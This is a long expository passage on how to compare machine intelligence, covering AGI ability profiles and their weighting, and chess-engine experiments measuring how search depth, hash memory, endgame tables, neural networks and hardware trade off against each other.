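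Early trials compared people with a simple learning program, and neither came out clearly ahead. Insa Cabrera (2011), in *Análisis de primeros prototipos de tests de inteligencia universales*, tested 20 doctoral students, researchers and teachers from a university department. Each did seven exercises, which involved moving among three to nine cells. Two other figures, called Good and Evil, moved through the same cells in a repeating pattern. Players earned rewards for sharing a cell with Good and lost points for sharing one with Evil, but the instructions didn't mention this.

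The program used Q-learning, a standard method that keeps a table of how much reward to expect from each action in each situation. It did the same exercises as the people. On a scale from −1 to 1, where random moves average 0, Q-learning averaged 0.259 and the people averaged 0.237. If there were no real difference, a gap at least this large would appear about half the time.

Several features of the trial helped Q-learning, and Insa Cabrera did not conclude that it is as intelligent as a researcher. Most of the people said they did not understand how the exercises worked until about halfway through. Insa Cabrera had tried 400 combinations of settings for the program, each in 1,000 practice sessions, and used the best one. The environments were also simple, with no social behaviour and little chance for players to use what they had learned in earlier exercises. Q-learning's rewards fell more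 consistently than people's as the patterns got more complex, so people might have done better than the program in harder environments, though Insa Cabrera was not sure of this.

The prototype also left out the adaptive part. Every subject faced the same range of environments and, under the instructions, speed didn't count. The trial is therefore no evidence against adapting a test to its subject's speed. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo conclude that the prototype could still be a universal test, but that it "does not measure intelligence properly". So a test that anyone can take can still fail to detect an obvious difference.

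### Ability profiles

A profile reports each ability separately, so it needs no weights. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) scores systems on ten abilities adapted from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed from a century of human test results. Each ability is worth up to 10 points, and a total of 100 means the system matches a well-educated adult on all ten.

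| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

GPT-5 dominates GPT-4, since it scores the same on three abilities and higher on seven. Their ranking therefore doesn't depend on weighting every ability equally, although the size of the gap does.

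The profile counts speed, memory, perception and knowledge as parts of intelligence, but it measures them by how well a system does on human tasks, not in steps per second or bytes. Both models got one speed point for each of reading, writing and arithmetic, and none for the other seven speed tests, which include reaction time and moving a mouse pointer. The points also stop at the adult level, so the profile can show where a system falls short of people but not how far it exceeds them. A machine that does arithmetic a million times faster than a person gets the same single point as one that only matches a person's speed.

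A strength in one ability can also hide a weakness in another. GPT-5 scored zero for storing new memories, but users can partly make up for this by putting whole documents into its context window, the text it can take into account at one time. Hendrycks and colleagues call this a "contortion". It takes a lot of computation and fails on tasks that need days or weeks of accumulated experience.

They therefore warn against relying on the total, because a system could score 90 points with no long-term storage and would then have a form of amnesia. They accept that other weights would also be reasonable, and recommend publishing the whole profile.

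Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, keeps the single score but changes how to calculate it. An ordinary average lets a strong ability make up fully for a weak one. Fourati uses a family of averages:

average with exponent p = ((s₁^p + … + s₁₀^p) / 10)^(1/p),

where s₁ to s₁₀ are the ten scores. With p = 1 this is the ordinary average, and as p falls, the weakest scores count for more. For two scores of 90 and 10, the result is 50 when p is 1, approaches 30 as p approaches 0, and is 18 when p is −1.

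GPT-5 scores 58% when p is 1 (a point more than in the original paper), 16% when p is 0 and 0% when p is −1. Averaged over all values of p from −1 to 1, its score is 24%, against 7% for GPT-4. GPT-4 never scores higher than GPT-5, because GPT-5 dominates it, but the gap depends on the measure. GPT-5's score is about twice GPT-4's when p is 1 and more than three times GPT-4's on the average.

Some of these figures depend on how Fourati handles zeros. A single zero would make the average zero whenever p is 0 or less, so Fourati replaces zeros with one millionth. With one billionth instead, GPT-5's 16% would fall to about 8%. Fourati points out that the 24% is close to the 18% or so that a version of GPT-5 scored on ARC-AGI-2, a difficult reasoning test. This is weak support, because two percentages on unrelated scales can easily be close by chance.

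The scores are now old. In August 2026, Hendrycks and colleagues' website still showed only GPT-4 and GPT-5, although much stronger models were available. In November, *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) still used their figures. It reduced the ten abilities to two dimensions and left out vision and hearing.

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind, proposes a rival framework with ten different headings, including attention, learning, social cognition and metacognition (a system's knowledge and control of its own thinking). For each heading, testers would give people and systems the same tasks under the same conditions and report the percentage of people each system outperforms. The people would be a representative sample of adults who had at least finished secondary school. Burnell and colleagues illustrate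 the method with invented profiles, because good tests don't yet exist for several of the headings.

The result depends on which people the system is compared with. Todd notes in *Do we already have AGI?* that employers mostly hire specialists rather than people picked at random. A system could beat 90% of adults at solving legal problems and still do worse than nearly every lawyer.

Burnell and colleagues leave speed out of their list of ten because it depends partly on hardware and network connections. They still want testers to measure it on every task, since a system that books a flight in a minute is more useful than one that takes six hours. They would test a system together with its built-in tools because people use the whole system, not the model alone. They admit that this is like saying a person becomes more intelligent when given a calculator.

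### How much smarter?

Even people who agree on the order of two systems may disagree about the distance between them. Hutter gives a perfect chess player an intelligence I of 1 and imagines programs that approach this limit steadily. Programs at 0.5, 0.9 and 0.99 then get closer and closer to perfection, and nothing dramatic happens. But someone could also measure them by

1 / (1 − I).

The same three programs now score 2, 10 and 100, and the score goes to infinity as I approaches 1. Both scales rank all programs in the same order. Hutter finds the first scale more plausible, because a program at 0.501 seems only a tiny bit smarter than one at 0.5, and the same should hold near 1.

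The second scale has ordinary uses, though. If I is the proportion of tasks that a system gets right, 1 / (1 − I) is the average number of tasks per failure. Engineers use a similar measure, the mean time between failures. Ord (2026) uses it in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* to show that one measure of a system can become infinite while another stays finite. A system that never makes a mistake has an infinite mean time between failures, but its reliability is 100%. Such a system is possible, and the infinite value doesn't make it infinitely intelligent.

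Real tests have the same ambiguity. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, 2026) announced a Google test of how reliably language models handle 544 prompts. If a model improves from one wrong answer to none, its score rises from 99.8% to 100%, which looks like a trivial gain. But its number of prompts per failure rises from 544 to a number too high for the test to determine.

Ord makes a similar point about a widely used measure from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. METR estimates how long a task can take a human before a model becomes too unreliable at it. If this time became infinite, the model would be perfectly reliable at tasks of the kind METR uses. It might still be bad at learning from experience or at creative work, and another system might solve much harder problems with less computation.

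Elo ratings don't provide a natural unit of intelligence either, because they are logarithmic. Suppose a chess program gains 400 points in each of three decades. Its rating rises in a straight line, but the ratio of its expected score to a fixed opponent's grows tenfold each decade. Ord notes that people who describe progress in computer chess as linear could just as well call it exponential.

If one system is smarter than another, it remains so on every scale that preserves the order. Ord also shows that some claims about growth don't depend on the exact scale. If a quantity grows without limit by a certain date, so does its logarithm, so an explosion of that kind appears on both scales. But "twice as smart" and "the gap is widening" have no meaning until someone picks a scale.

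A small difference on a bounded scale can still have large effects. Hutter suggests that among systems close to the theoretical maximum, a tiny lead might decide which of them survives or gains power, as a fraction of a second can decide a race. It may therefore be more useful to ask how often one system would win, or how much more it would get done, than how much smarter it is.

### Superiority without a single number

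Sceptics sometimes argue that superintelligence makes no sense because intelligence has no single scale. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares reply in the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, their book about the dangers of superhuman AI. *Is “intelligence” a simple scalar quantity?* agrees that intelligence is not one number and that progress can run into bottlenecks. But animal intelligence isn't one number either, and people are still far ahead of chimpanzees. People have also been to the moon despite their many mental limitations. The supplement argues that a similar gap could open between AI and people.

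The reply can use a looser standard than strict dominance, calling one system smarter if it comes out ahead under every reasonable set of weights. Strict dominance is too strict because it would leave people and chimpanzees unranked if chimpanzees did better at even one mental task. In the table, A beats C whenever puzzles count for more than 37.5% of the total, so someone who gives puzzles 40% and someone who gives them 80% would agree that A is ahead.

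People still have to agree on which weights are reasonable. This is easy when comparing people with chimpanzees, because only very odd weights would put the chimpanzees ahead. It is much harder for A and C, because a translation agency could reasonably give puzzles no weight. The reply therefore works for large, broad gaps but helps little when systems are close. Like Hutter's comparison with dogs, it also leaves open whether there is another such gap above people.

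## How far one resource can replace another in chess engines

Choosing weights would be easier if extra speed could always make up for missing memory or knowledge at a fixed rate. A tester could then convert any set of resources into an equivalent amount of speed and compare engines on that basis. Chess engines are well suited to testing whether resources can be exchanged this way, because an operator can change one resource, leave the others alone and play thousands of games to measure the effect in Elo points.

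### Preparation and deliberation

A chess program can find a good move by using stored knowledge of similar positions or by searching ahead. *Learning to Play* (2026) calls this combination of search and evaluation the cornerstone of game-playing programs since the early papers of Turing and the mathematician Claude Shannon. In 1990 Allen Newell, one of the founders of AI research, gave the two parts more general names, "preparation" for the knowledge a system has stored before a task and "deliberation" for the searching it does during the task.

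Newell pictured the trade-off as a chart with preparation (stored knowledge) on one axis and deliberation (search) on the other. Each program is a point on the chart, and curves join the points with equal performance. A designer can move along a curve by adding knowledge and reducing search, or the reverse. The slope of the curve is the rate of substitution, which is how much of one resource makes up for losing a unit of the other. If this rate were always the same, the curves would be parallel straight lines.

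In principle, search and knowledge can each replace the other entirely. Junghanns and Schaeffer (1997) point out in *Search Versus Knowledge in Game-Playing Programs Revisited* that perfect knowledge makes search unnecessary, and exhaustive search makes rules of thumb unnecessary. An engine with endgame tables has perfect knowledge once seven pieces are left. Neither perfect knowledge nor exhaustive search is feasible for a whole game of chess, so every engine uses a mixture of knowledge and search.

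Some engines have improved a great deal without any extra speed. Berliner (1990), who led the team behind Hitech, reported that its American rating had risen from 2150 in 1985 to 2413 on hardware that was no faster. He was arguing against rivals who thought that a chess computer needed only enough speed. His figures don't separate the effect of better knowledge from that of a better search procedure.

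### What extra speed buys

In alpha-beta search, each further half-move multiplies the work by about six, on Regan's estimate. An engine that becomes 1,000 times as fast can therefore look d half-moves further ahead, where

6^d = 1,000, so d = log 1,000 / log 6 ≈ 3.9.

An engine that used to search ten half-moves ahead now searches just under fourteen. With plain minimax and 35 possible moves per turn, the same speed-up would add fewer than two half-moves.

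A few half-moves can make a big difference to the results, so speed is worth more than this suggests. The computer scientist Monty Newborn suggested an early rule that doubling a program's speed adds 100 rating points. A 1,000-fold speed-up is about ten doublings, so it would add 1,000 rating points. A player with that lead drops only about three game points in 1,000 games. By the same rule, Hitech's 263 rating points were equivalent to a sixfold increase in speed.

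In the late 1970s, Ken Thompson tested how much search depth matters by having his chess computer Belle play 20-game matches against a copy of itself that searched one half-move less deeply. Belle scored 16 points out of 20 when it searched four half-moves ahead against three, and 14.5 when it searched five against four. The Elo formula converts these scores to leads of about 240 and 170 points, though 20 games are far too few to show that the second lead was really smaller. Thompson then played every pairing of depths from four to nine. Up to a rating of about 2000, the results agreed with Newborn's rule, since one more half-move took about two and a half doublings of speed and added about 250 points. Above 2000, each extra half-move added fewer points.

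Junghanns, Schaeffer and colleagues (1997), in *Diminishing Returns for Additional Search in Chess*, concluded that chess follows the same trade-off between search and knowledge as Othello and checkers, where the benefit of searching deeper clearly fell with depth. Other researchers had doubted that the benefit shrank at all in chess. The paper describes several experiments in which a chess program that searched one half-move deeper than its opponent kept scoring about 80% of the points, however deep both programs already searched. Junghanns and Schaeffer considered these results misleading and attributed them to properties of chess and of the programs.

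Later engines searched deeply enough to make the decline obvious. In an experiment with Houdini 3, a leading engine of 2013, doubling the search from 2,000 to 4,000 positions per move added 303 points, while doubling it from about 2 million to 4 million added 79. The ten doublings from 4,000 positions to 4 million still added about 1,600 points in total, more than Newborn's rule predicts, because the early doublings added so much.

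Such totals are probably too high, because matches between versions of the same program tend to exaggerate rating differences. *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware*, a blog post from 2021, gives the example of two versions of Stockfish that were 631 points apart in the developers' own tests but only 379 apart on a rating list with many other engines.

Stockfish shows the same decline when its testers set the depth directly. According to Stockfish's *Useful data*, a page of test results, searching nine half-moves deep instead of eight was worth 186 points, while searching 18 deep instead of 17 was worth only 52. These depths are nominal, since the engine skips most moves, and reaching them now takes much less computation. From the starting position, Stockfish 17 examined about 630,000 positions to reach depth 20 and about 420 million to reach depth 50. That is 670 times the work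 for 30 more half-moves. At the factor of six per half-move, the same increase would have added fewer than four. The benefit of an extra half-move therefore varies, and two engines that report the same depth may have done very different amounts of work.

The benefit of searching deeper does shrink, although draws could explain part of the decline, since they reduce the rating gap between strong players. Stockfish's testers also calculate a normalised gap that allows for how much the results vary, and this also fell, from 289 at the lower depth to 105 at the higher one.

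The evidence is mixed on whether an engine with better knowledge gains less from extra time. In games with five seconds per side, 20% more time was worth 38 points to Stockfish 7 and 25 to Stockfish 15. In a second set of matches, covering versions 5 to 17.1, 20% more time was worth between 28 and 39 points, with no clear trend.

### More time or more processors

For chess engines, eight processors are only roughly equivalent to one that is eight times as fast, although counting parallel steps towards speed treats them as equal. At a normal time control of 60 seconds per side plus 0.6 seconds per move, Stockfish gained about 179 rating points from using eight processor threads. It gained about 218 from eight times the thinking time, or 73 per doubling. Each figure comes from 1,000 games and has a margin of error of about 15 points.

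When eight threads run an alpha-beta search at once, some start on lines before the result that would have ruled those lines out is available, and some duplicate each other's work.

Stockfish's developers calculate an efficiency of 82% by dividing a rating gain of 179 points by one of 218. But at 73 points per doubling of thinking time, 179 points correspond to about 5.5 times the thinking time, so the eight threads were equivalent to at most five or six perfectly efficient ones. With 64 threads and a short game, the engine had to examine about twice as many positions as a single thread to play equally well. This extra work shrinks as games get longer. The developers estimate that more than 300 threads could reach 80% efficiency or better in championship games, though they call extrapolating that far a leap of faith.

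The value of speed also depends on the length of the game. In games with ten seconds per side, eight threads gained 327 points over one thread, and a single thread given eight times as long beat the eight threads by another 66. Eight times the thinking time therefore added about 393 points, or 131 per doubling, compared with 73 per doubling in the 60-second games.

A programmer can make an engine faster without changing the hardware. The first layer of Stockfish's network adds up contributions from the pieces on their squares. A move changes only a few of these, so the engine keeps the previous sum and adjusts it. When the developers switched this shortcut off, the engine slowed from 1.29 million positions per second to 0.70 million and lost 68 points in 60-second games. The network gave the same evaluations as before, so the whole loss came from the lower speed. That is about 76 points per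 doubling of speed, close to the 73 the engine gained from extra time.

### A smaller hash table

The figure of roughly 75 points per doubling lets us express a loss of memory as a loss of thinking time. The hash table is the obvious resource to cut, because if a position drops out of it, the engine can spend time searching that position again.

Stockfish's developers tested version 15.1 with tables of various sizes. In 60-second games, cutting the table from 64 megabytes to 16 made no measurable difference, but cutting it to 1 megabyte weakened the engine by 48 points. In games with 240 seconds per side, cutting the table from 256 megabytes to 64 again made no measurable difference, but cutting it to 1 megabyte weakened the engine by 95 points.

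A 1-megabyte table holds only about 100,000 positions, at ten bytes each. An engine that searches a million positions per second can fill it in a tenth of a second, and then has to overwrite old results or discard new ones. In the 60-second games, the smallest table was 90% full on average and the 64-megabyte table was 11% full. The developers recommend keeping the table less than 30% full.

The two sets of games match closely if the longer games get four times the memory:

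| Table, 60-second games | Points lost | Table, 240-second games | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 MB | 11 | 32 MB | 12 |
| 4 MB | 22 | 16 MB | 21 |
| 2 MB | 30 | 8 MB | 32 |
| 1 MB | 48 | 4 MB | 52 |

Over this range, the loss depends almost entirely on the engine's memory per second of thinking, which supports the developers' advice to enlarge the table for longer games. Speed and memory are therefore partly complements, since an engine with more of one can use more of the other.

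Thinking time and memory can also replace each other, within limits. At 75 points per doubling of thinking time, making up the 48 points lost with the smallest table would take a bit over 50% more time. An engine with 1 megabyte and 95 seconds should therefore play about as well as one with 64 megabytes and 60 seconds. This is a rough estimate, because the engine would have more positions to store during the extra time, and because the tests used different versions and opening positions. In the longer games, making up the 95 points would take about two and a half times the thinking time at the same rate, and probably more, since extra time adds less strength in longer games.

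The rate of substitution between speed and memory therefore varies greatly. In the 240-second games, reducing the table to a quarter of its size lowered playing strength by less than a point when it started at 256 megabytes and by 43 points when it started at 4 megabytes. According to the 2021 blog post, table size has very little influence on strength, perhaps a few points. This is right for the sizes most people use, where Newell's curve would be flat, but wrong for very small tables.

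### Endgame tables against a better evaluation

Search can also replace stored knowledge. Stockfish's developers measured this by playing matches between two copies of the same version, only one of which had the tables for all endings with up to six pieces. They kept these tables in working memory so the engine could read them quickly. Each side had ten seconds per game plus a tenth of a second per move.

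The tables added between 14 and 17 points to every version from Stockfish 6 to Stockfish 11, the last release with only a handwritten evaluation. The gain fell to 7 points in Stockfish 12, which introduced the neural network, and was then 11 points in version 13, 7 in version 14 and 2.7 in version 15, with a margin of error of 1.4 each time. The network is more than a thousand times smaller than the tables and contains no complete list of results for any ending, yet it replaced most of their benefit. Other improvements to the engine between versions may also have reduced the gain.

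A newer test found no measurable benefit. Uski (2025), in *Brand-new Stockfish tablebase test*, cited 50,000 games in which Stockfish 17.1 gained 1.3 points from the six-piece tables, with a margin of error of 1.5. This time the engine read the tables from a fast disk, which could have slowed it down. Uski had noticed in tests of pure endings that tables seemed to do harm until the computer had copied them into working memory, which might take 1,000 games. Another forum member suspected that the delay was very small on modern disks. The chess programmer Jörg Oster wondered whether the one-sided openings had affected the result, but thought that engines had become too strong for the tables to make a measurable difference.

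Giving the engine more time has a similar effect. The six-piece tables gave a development version of Stockfish 10 about 20 points in ten-second games and 11 in 60-second games, because with more time the engine could calculate more of the endings without them.

The benefit also grows far more slowly than the tables do. In the ten-second games, tables for up to four pieces added nothing measurable. The five-piece tables, at less than a gigabyte, added 9 points, and the six-piece tables added another 11 for about 150 times the storage. Seven-piece tables take more than 100 times as much storage as six-piece tables. In *8man Endgame Tablebases ELO gain?*, Infu estimated that eight-piece tables would need about 1.7 petabytes, and asked whether tables could justify such growth or whether their benefit might suddenly jump once they covered more pieces.

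*Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* gives a much higher value, stating that seven-piece tables "seem to be worth about 50 ELO", but it describes no test behind the figure. In Stockfish's tests, six-piece tables never added more than about 20 points, and their value had dropped to 7 or less for the version that was current when the post appeared. Seven-piece tables could be worth somewhat more because seven-piece endings come up earlier in the game, but 50 points for a modern Stockfish is hard to believe without a direct measurement.

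All these figures are averages over whole games, and an engine usually decides the game before it reaches an ending it could misplay. Stockfish's documentation accordingly says that tables bring a limited increase in strength "for general play". Search would replace the tables much less well in games started from difficult endings, such as the one that defeated Browne.

The network added more to Stockfish's strength than the tables did. In games with five seconds per side, Stockfish 12 was between 174 and 217 points stronger than Stockfish 11, depending on the opening positions, and the network was the main change. If Stockfish 11 had kept gaining strength at the rate it did from 20% more time, it would have needed between two and two and a half times the thinking time to catch up. This estimates how much thinking time the network's knowledge can replace, but only in very fast games. In longer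 games, each doubling of time adds less strength, so making up the same lead would take a larger multiple of the thinking time.

### Chess without search

With enough knowledge in a network, a program can play chess well without looking ahead at all. *Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search*, a 2024 paper by Anian Ruoss and colleagues at DeepMind, describes such a program. Its largest network, with 270 million parameters, estimates the chance of winning after each legal move, and the program plays the move with the highest estimate. In fast games against people on Lichess, it reached a rating of 2895 on the site's own scale, which is grandmaster level, but it did much worse against other engines.

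On Newell's chart, this is almost pure preparation, but the program still needs a lot of computing. The network performs about two operations per adjustable number for each of the roughly 80 symbols it reads, so scoring a single move takes around 40 billion operations. That is probably at least as much arithmetic as one processor core can do in 50 milliseconds, the time Stockfish took to score a move for the network's training data. Knowledge replaced the search but not the need for speed, because the program does a lot of arithmetic on each of a few dozen positions instead of a little on each of many.

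The knowledge also came from search in the first place. DeepMind took 10 million games that people had played on Lichess and had Stockfish 16 score every legal move in each position, with 50 milliseconds per move. This produced more than 15 billion scores, at a cost of

15.3 billion × 0.05 seconds ≈ 24 years

of processor time, which DeepMind paid for by running many processors at once. The training of the network came on top of that. The network learned to predict in one step what Stockfish had found by searching, and it still played less well than Stockfish did with 50 milliseconds per move.

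*Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024), by Daniel Monroe and Philip Chalmers, describes networks that matched DeepMind's with a thirtieth of the computation, mainly because they represent the geometry of the board better. This reduction came from the design of the network, so it counts as an improvement in the program. Late in 2024, DeepMind returned to search and reported that a language model trained on board games, which had already learned a great deal about chess, played considerably better when it could look ahead.

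Stockfish's own network stores computation in the same way. It was trained on positions scored by Leela, which had learned by playing against itself on volunteers' computers. Lichess credits the seven-piece endgame tables to Bojun Guo, who generated them with Ronald de Man's program on two machines, one with 384 processor threads and more than a terabyte of memory.

In each case someone did the computing once, and every copy of the engine can now use the result. A match with a time limit counts only what the engine does after the clock starts. That is reasonable for a user who downloads the files free of charge, but someone who wants to know how well a program works things out would miss most of the work. Two engines in a match may have equal processors and equal time, and one may still benefit from 24 more years of computing.

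Stored computation also has to cover the right positions. DeepMind's network takes only the current position as input, so it cannot detect whether a move repeats an earlier position and lets the opponent claim a draw. A search program that stores the game so far can check this with very little computation. No amount of further training on single positions would give the network the game history, which is not in its input.

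### The price of a second line

An engine can apparently trade output against other resources, since Stockfish plays worse when it has to produce more output. It can report several candidate moves, each with a predicted line of play. In 60-second games, reporting two lines instead of one lowered Stockfish 15.1's rating by about 97 points, and reporting five lowered it by 235.

This loss comes from the extra search rather than from bandwidth, since a line of 20 half-moves carries only about 100 bits, which any modern connection sends in far less than a thousandth of a second. To find the best move, alpha-beta search only has to show that every other move is worse, and it can often do so quickly. To report the second-best move as well, the engine has to work out how good that move is and show that the remaining moves are worse still. Stockfish's developers say that computing the other moves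 takes resources away from the best one. If each doubling of thinking time adds 75 points, reporting the second line weakens the engine as much as cutting its thinking time by about 60%.

The same setting makes the engine stronger if the testers fix the depth instead of the time. When Stockfish searched to a depth of 18 with practically unlimited time, asking for two lines added 46 points and asking for five added 64. The extra work presumably made it examine some good moves that it would otherwise have skipped. Under a time limit, the time spent on this work hurt the engine more than the work helped.

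## Whether the stronger chess program stays stronger when budgets change

In 1997 IBM's supercomputer Deep Blue beat the reigning world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3½ points to 2½. The machine evaluated 200 million positions per second, according to IBM's *Deep Blue*. Twelve years later, the program Pocket Fritz 4, running on a mobile phone, won a tournament in Buenos Aires with 9½ points out of 10 against a field that included grandmasters. It examined fewer than 20,000 positions per second, less than a ten-thousandth as many as Deep Blue.

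ChessBase's *Breakthrough performance by Pocket Fritz 4 in Buenos Aires* (2009) puts this performance at 2938 Elo points. HIARCS's *Mercosur Cup 2009*, a page by the makers of the program's engine, adds that this is higher than Kasparov's peak rating. The figure is right, but a different result in one game would have changed it greatly. The ten opponents had an average rating of about 2427, and the Elo formula converts a score of 95% into a lead of about 511 points. If one of the wins had been a draw, the performance would have dropped to about 2809, and if the one draw had been a win, it would have been infinite. The evidence on Deep Blue is even weaker. AI Impacts points out that winning the match doesn't show that Deep Blue deserved a higher rating than Kasparov. Both machines played roughly as well as the best people, and it is hard to say more than that.

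Someone who counts resources as part of intelligence would therefore rate the two systems about equal at chess, while someone who judges performance relative to the resources used would rate the telephone far higher. Deutsch, whose claim doesn't cover chess programs, could credit the telephone's success to what programmers had learned in the meantime. A sceptic about rankings would say that each result is one point on a performance curve, and that we don't know the rest of either curve.

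Most people would guess that Pocket Fritz would easily beat Deep Blue if both had the same computing power. This assumes that a program that plays better with little computing power also plays better with a lot. Nobody can easily check this for Deep Blue, because much of its program was built into 480 special-purpose chips, but other pairs of programs are easier to test.

### Slowing Stockfish down to Kasparov's level

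Hippke (2020), in *Measuring hardware overhang*, asked how well a modern program would play on the computers of Kasparov's day. "Hardware overhang" means that existing computers are already powerful enough for some task, and only a good enough program is missing. Hippke took Stockfish 8, a 2016 version without a neural network, and imitated slower computers by limiting how many positions it could examine. Hippke then rated it at each speed, using about 10,000 simulated matches against slower copies of itself and older engines.

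Hippke then looked for real processors with those speeds. Stockfish 8 fell to Kasparov's level, a rating of about 2850, when slowed to 68 million instructions per second. A desktop computer with a 486 processor from 1994 could execute 70 million. With a better program, such a computer could apparently have matched Kasparov three years before IBM's supercomputer did.

Hippke repeated the experiment in *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* (2021). Stockfish 8 had a rating of 3302 on an independent list when it examined about 17.5 million positions per move. Hippke halved this number again and again, and used matches between faster and slower copies to estimate how many points each halving cost. In this selection from the results, each row has a quarter of the positions of the row above:

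| Positions per move | Rating of Stockfish 8 |
|---|---|
| 17,476,000 | 3302 |
| 4,369,000 | 3268 |
| 1,092,000 | 3205 |
| 273,000 | 3030 |
| 68,000 | 2802 |
| 17,000 | 2439 |
| 4,300 | 1903 |

The first cut to a quarter cost 34 points and the last cost 536.

This time Hippke measured how fast Stockfish ran on old processors instead of estimating its speed from their instructions per second, and concluded that it would have reached Kasparov's level on a computer from 1997, not 1994. The desktop programs available at the time did not reach that level until about 2006.

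The later date may be wrong, because other figures in the same post point to an earlier one. Stockfish 8 examined 6,200 positions per second on a 75-megahertz Pentium from 1995. The rating of 3302 came from games with an average of 22.5 seconds per move. In that time the Pentium would examine about 140,000 positions, enough for a rating of nearly 3000. Hippke also gave the program more memory than very old computers had, which makes it look stronger than it would have been on them. But matches between copies of one program exaggerate rating differences, so the slowed program may have been stronger than its rating in the table. A rating from a list of engines is also only loosely comparable with Kasparov's.

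The date is therefore uncertain by several years, but the ranking is clear. On late-1990s hardware, Stockfish 8 would have been far stronger than the programs people wrote for that hardware. Its lead shrank on the slowest machines, from the 386 processor era of the 1980s. Hippke's explanation is that a very slow computer can't do much with any program.

### Christiano's two-way test

Slowing down the new program is only half of a proper comparison. Christiano (2021), in *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?*, offered a prize of up to $10,000 to anyone who did both halves:

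- Run the old program on a computer of its time, and find out how little computing the new program needs to match it.
- Run the new program on a computer of its own time, and find out how much computing the old program needs to match it.

Christiano, an AI researcher, wanted to separate three causes of progress: better programs, bigger computers, and programs better suited to bigger computers. In his invented example, the new program needs only 1% of the old computer's power to beat the old one, while the old program needs 10,000 times the new computer's power to compete.

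Performance curves show how both could be true. Put the amount of computing on the horizontal axis, with each doubling taking up the same distance, and playing strength on the vertical axis. Each half of the test measures the horizontal distance between the two curves. Slowing the new program down measures it at the old program's strength, while speeding the old program up measures it at the new program's strength. The two distances are sure to agree only if the curves are parallel, which means that for some fixed number k,

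strength of new program with computing c = strength of old program with computing k × c,

whatever c is.

There is no reason to expect the stronger chess program to stay stronger when budgets change, because programmers fit programs to the machines they have. Someone with a slow computer won't use a method that must search millions of positions before it helps, and someone with a fast one has little reason to care how well the program plays after searching a thousand. The old program's strength may even level off below the new program's, in which case the factor by which its computing must grow to match the new program is infinite.

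Christiano also asked testers to match the old machine's memory, and preferably to leave out endgame tables, opening books and learned rules that took more computing to produce than the old programmers had available.

Hippke compared Stockfish 3, from 2013, with Stockfish 13, from 2021. *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* reports that Stockfish 3 needed about 32 times as much computing to match Stockfish 13. A good desktop processor of 2021 ran Stockfish about eight times as fast as one from 2013, and giving the old version eight times as much computing closed 189 points of the 379-point gap. By this measure, faster hardware accounts for half of the progress over those eight years. If the gap is instead taken to be 631 points, as in the developers' own tests, hardware accounts for only 30%.

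In the other direction, Hippke found that Stockfish 13 matched Stockfish 3 with about a thirtieth of the computing. The two halves of the test therefore agree for this pair, although the factor of 30 comes from just ten games.

The other figures are also rough. All the games lasted 30 seconds or less, and Hippke only assumed that longer ones would give similar results. The two findings about Stockfish 3 also fit together poorly. A factor of eight is three doublings, and these closed 189 points, so the two further doublings needed to reach a factor of 32 must have closed the other 190, even though later doublings normally add less than earlier ones. An estimate from 100 games can easily be wrong by tens of points, though Hippke considered that many games enough for a useful estimate.

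### A program that lost every game

Hippke wanted to use Fritz, a leading program of 1997, but its early versions couldn't communicate with modern testing software. Rebel 6.0, another strong program of the 1990s, could do so through an adaptor. Hippke ran it against Stockfish 14 overnight with equal time, and Stockfish won all 1,000 games.

This result shows which program is stronger but not by how much. Solving the Elo formula for the rating difference gives

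d = 400 × log₁₀(score / (1 − score)),

and with a score of 1 the difference is infinite. To get a finite figure, the weaker program has to draw at least one game. Slowing Stockfish down would have made the match closer, but, as *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* notes, that is a different experiment.

Hippke later rented a faster computer and ran 1,911 games between Rebel 6.0 and Stockfish 13. Rebel drew 18 and won none, which put it about 940 points behind. At that rate the first match should have produced about nine draws, so its conditions were probably harder on Rebel. Comparing the new result with an old rating list, Hippke estimated that Rebel had gained only 274 points from about 200 times as much computing as it had on a Pentium in the 1990s, or about 36 points per doubling. If further doublings added as much, Rebel would need about 26 more to catch up, or some 70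 million times the computing, and it would need even more if they added less.

In the other direction, Stockfish 13 matched Rebel with an eight-hundredth of its thinking time, or 0.026 seconds per move against 21. The figure of 70 million is unreliable because it is extrapolated from two separate rating lists, but even if it is thousands of times too high, the results in the two directions would still differ greatly.

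Christiano drew a similar conclusion about Fritz, which won the computer world championship in 1995. From Hippke's graphs he estimated that Stockfish 8 could have won that championship with about a fiftieth of the computing. Reaching 2015 strength with Fritz, however, was basically impossible. Computers therefore contributed more than programs to later progress if the target is 1995 strength, but less if it is 2015 strength.

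### Leela on a slow processor

In all these pairs, the newer program was stronger whenever both had the same budget, though the size of its lead changed with the budget. But whether Stockfish 8 or the neural-network engine Leela was stronger depended on the budget.

Which chess program is stronger depends on how much computing they have. Networks like Leela's can beat traditional engines on suitable modern hardware, but Hippke found that Leela lost more strength than Stockfish 8 did on slow ordinary processors. Hippke estimated that Leela would play at about 3000 on a 200-megahertz Pentium under tournament conditions, and that Stockfish 8 would reach the same level with half the computing. In a comment on Christiano's post, Hippke added that Leela does slightly better than traditional programs as computing increases and worse as it decreases.

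This is probably because a slow processor can run Leela's network on very few positions, whereas Stockfish 8's handwritten formula takes so little computation that the processor can apply it to many. A computer with too little memory can't run a large network at all, so any program that fits will win.

Which program is stronger also depends on the kind of processor. Graphics chips do the same operation on many numbers at once, which suits a large network much better than alpha-beta search. Leela could therefore be stronger than Stockfish 8 on one machine and weaker on another, even if both machines carry out the same number of steps per second. Hippke's comparison used ordinary processors, so it is weak evidence about which program would win on a slow graphics chip.

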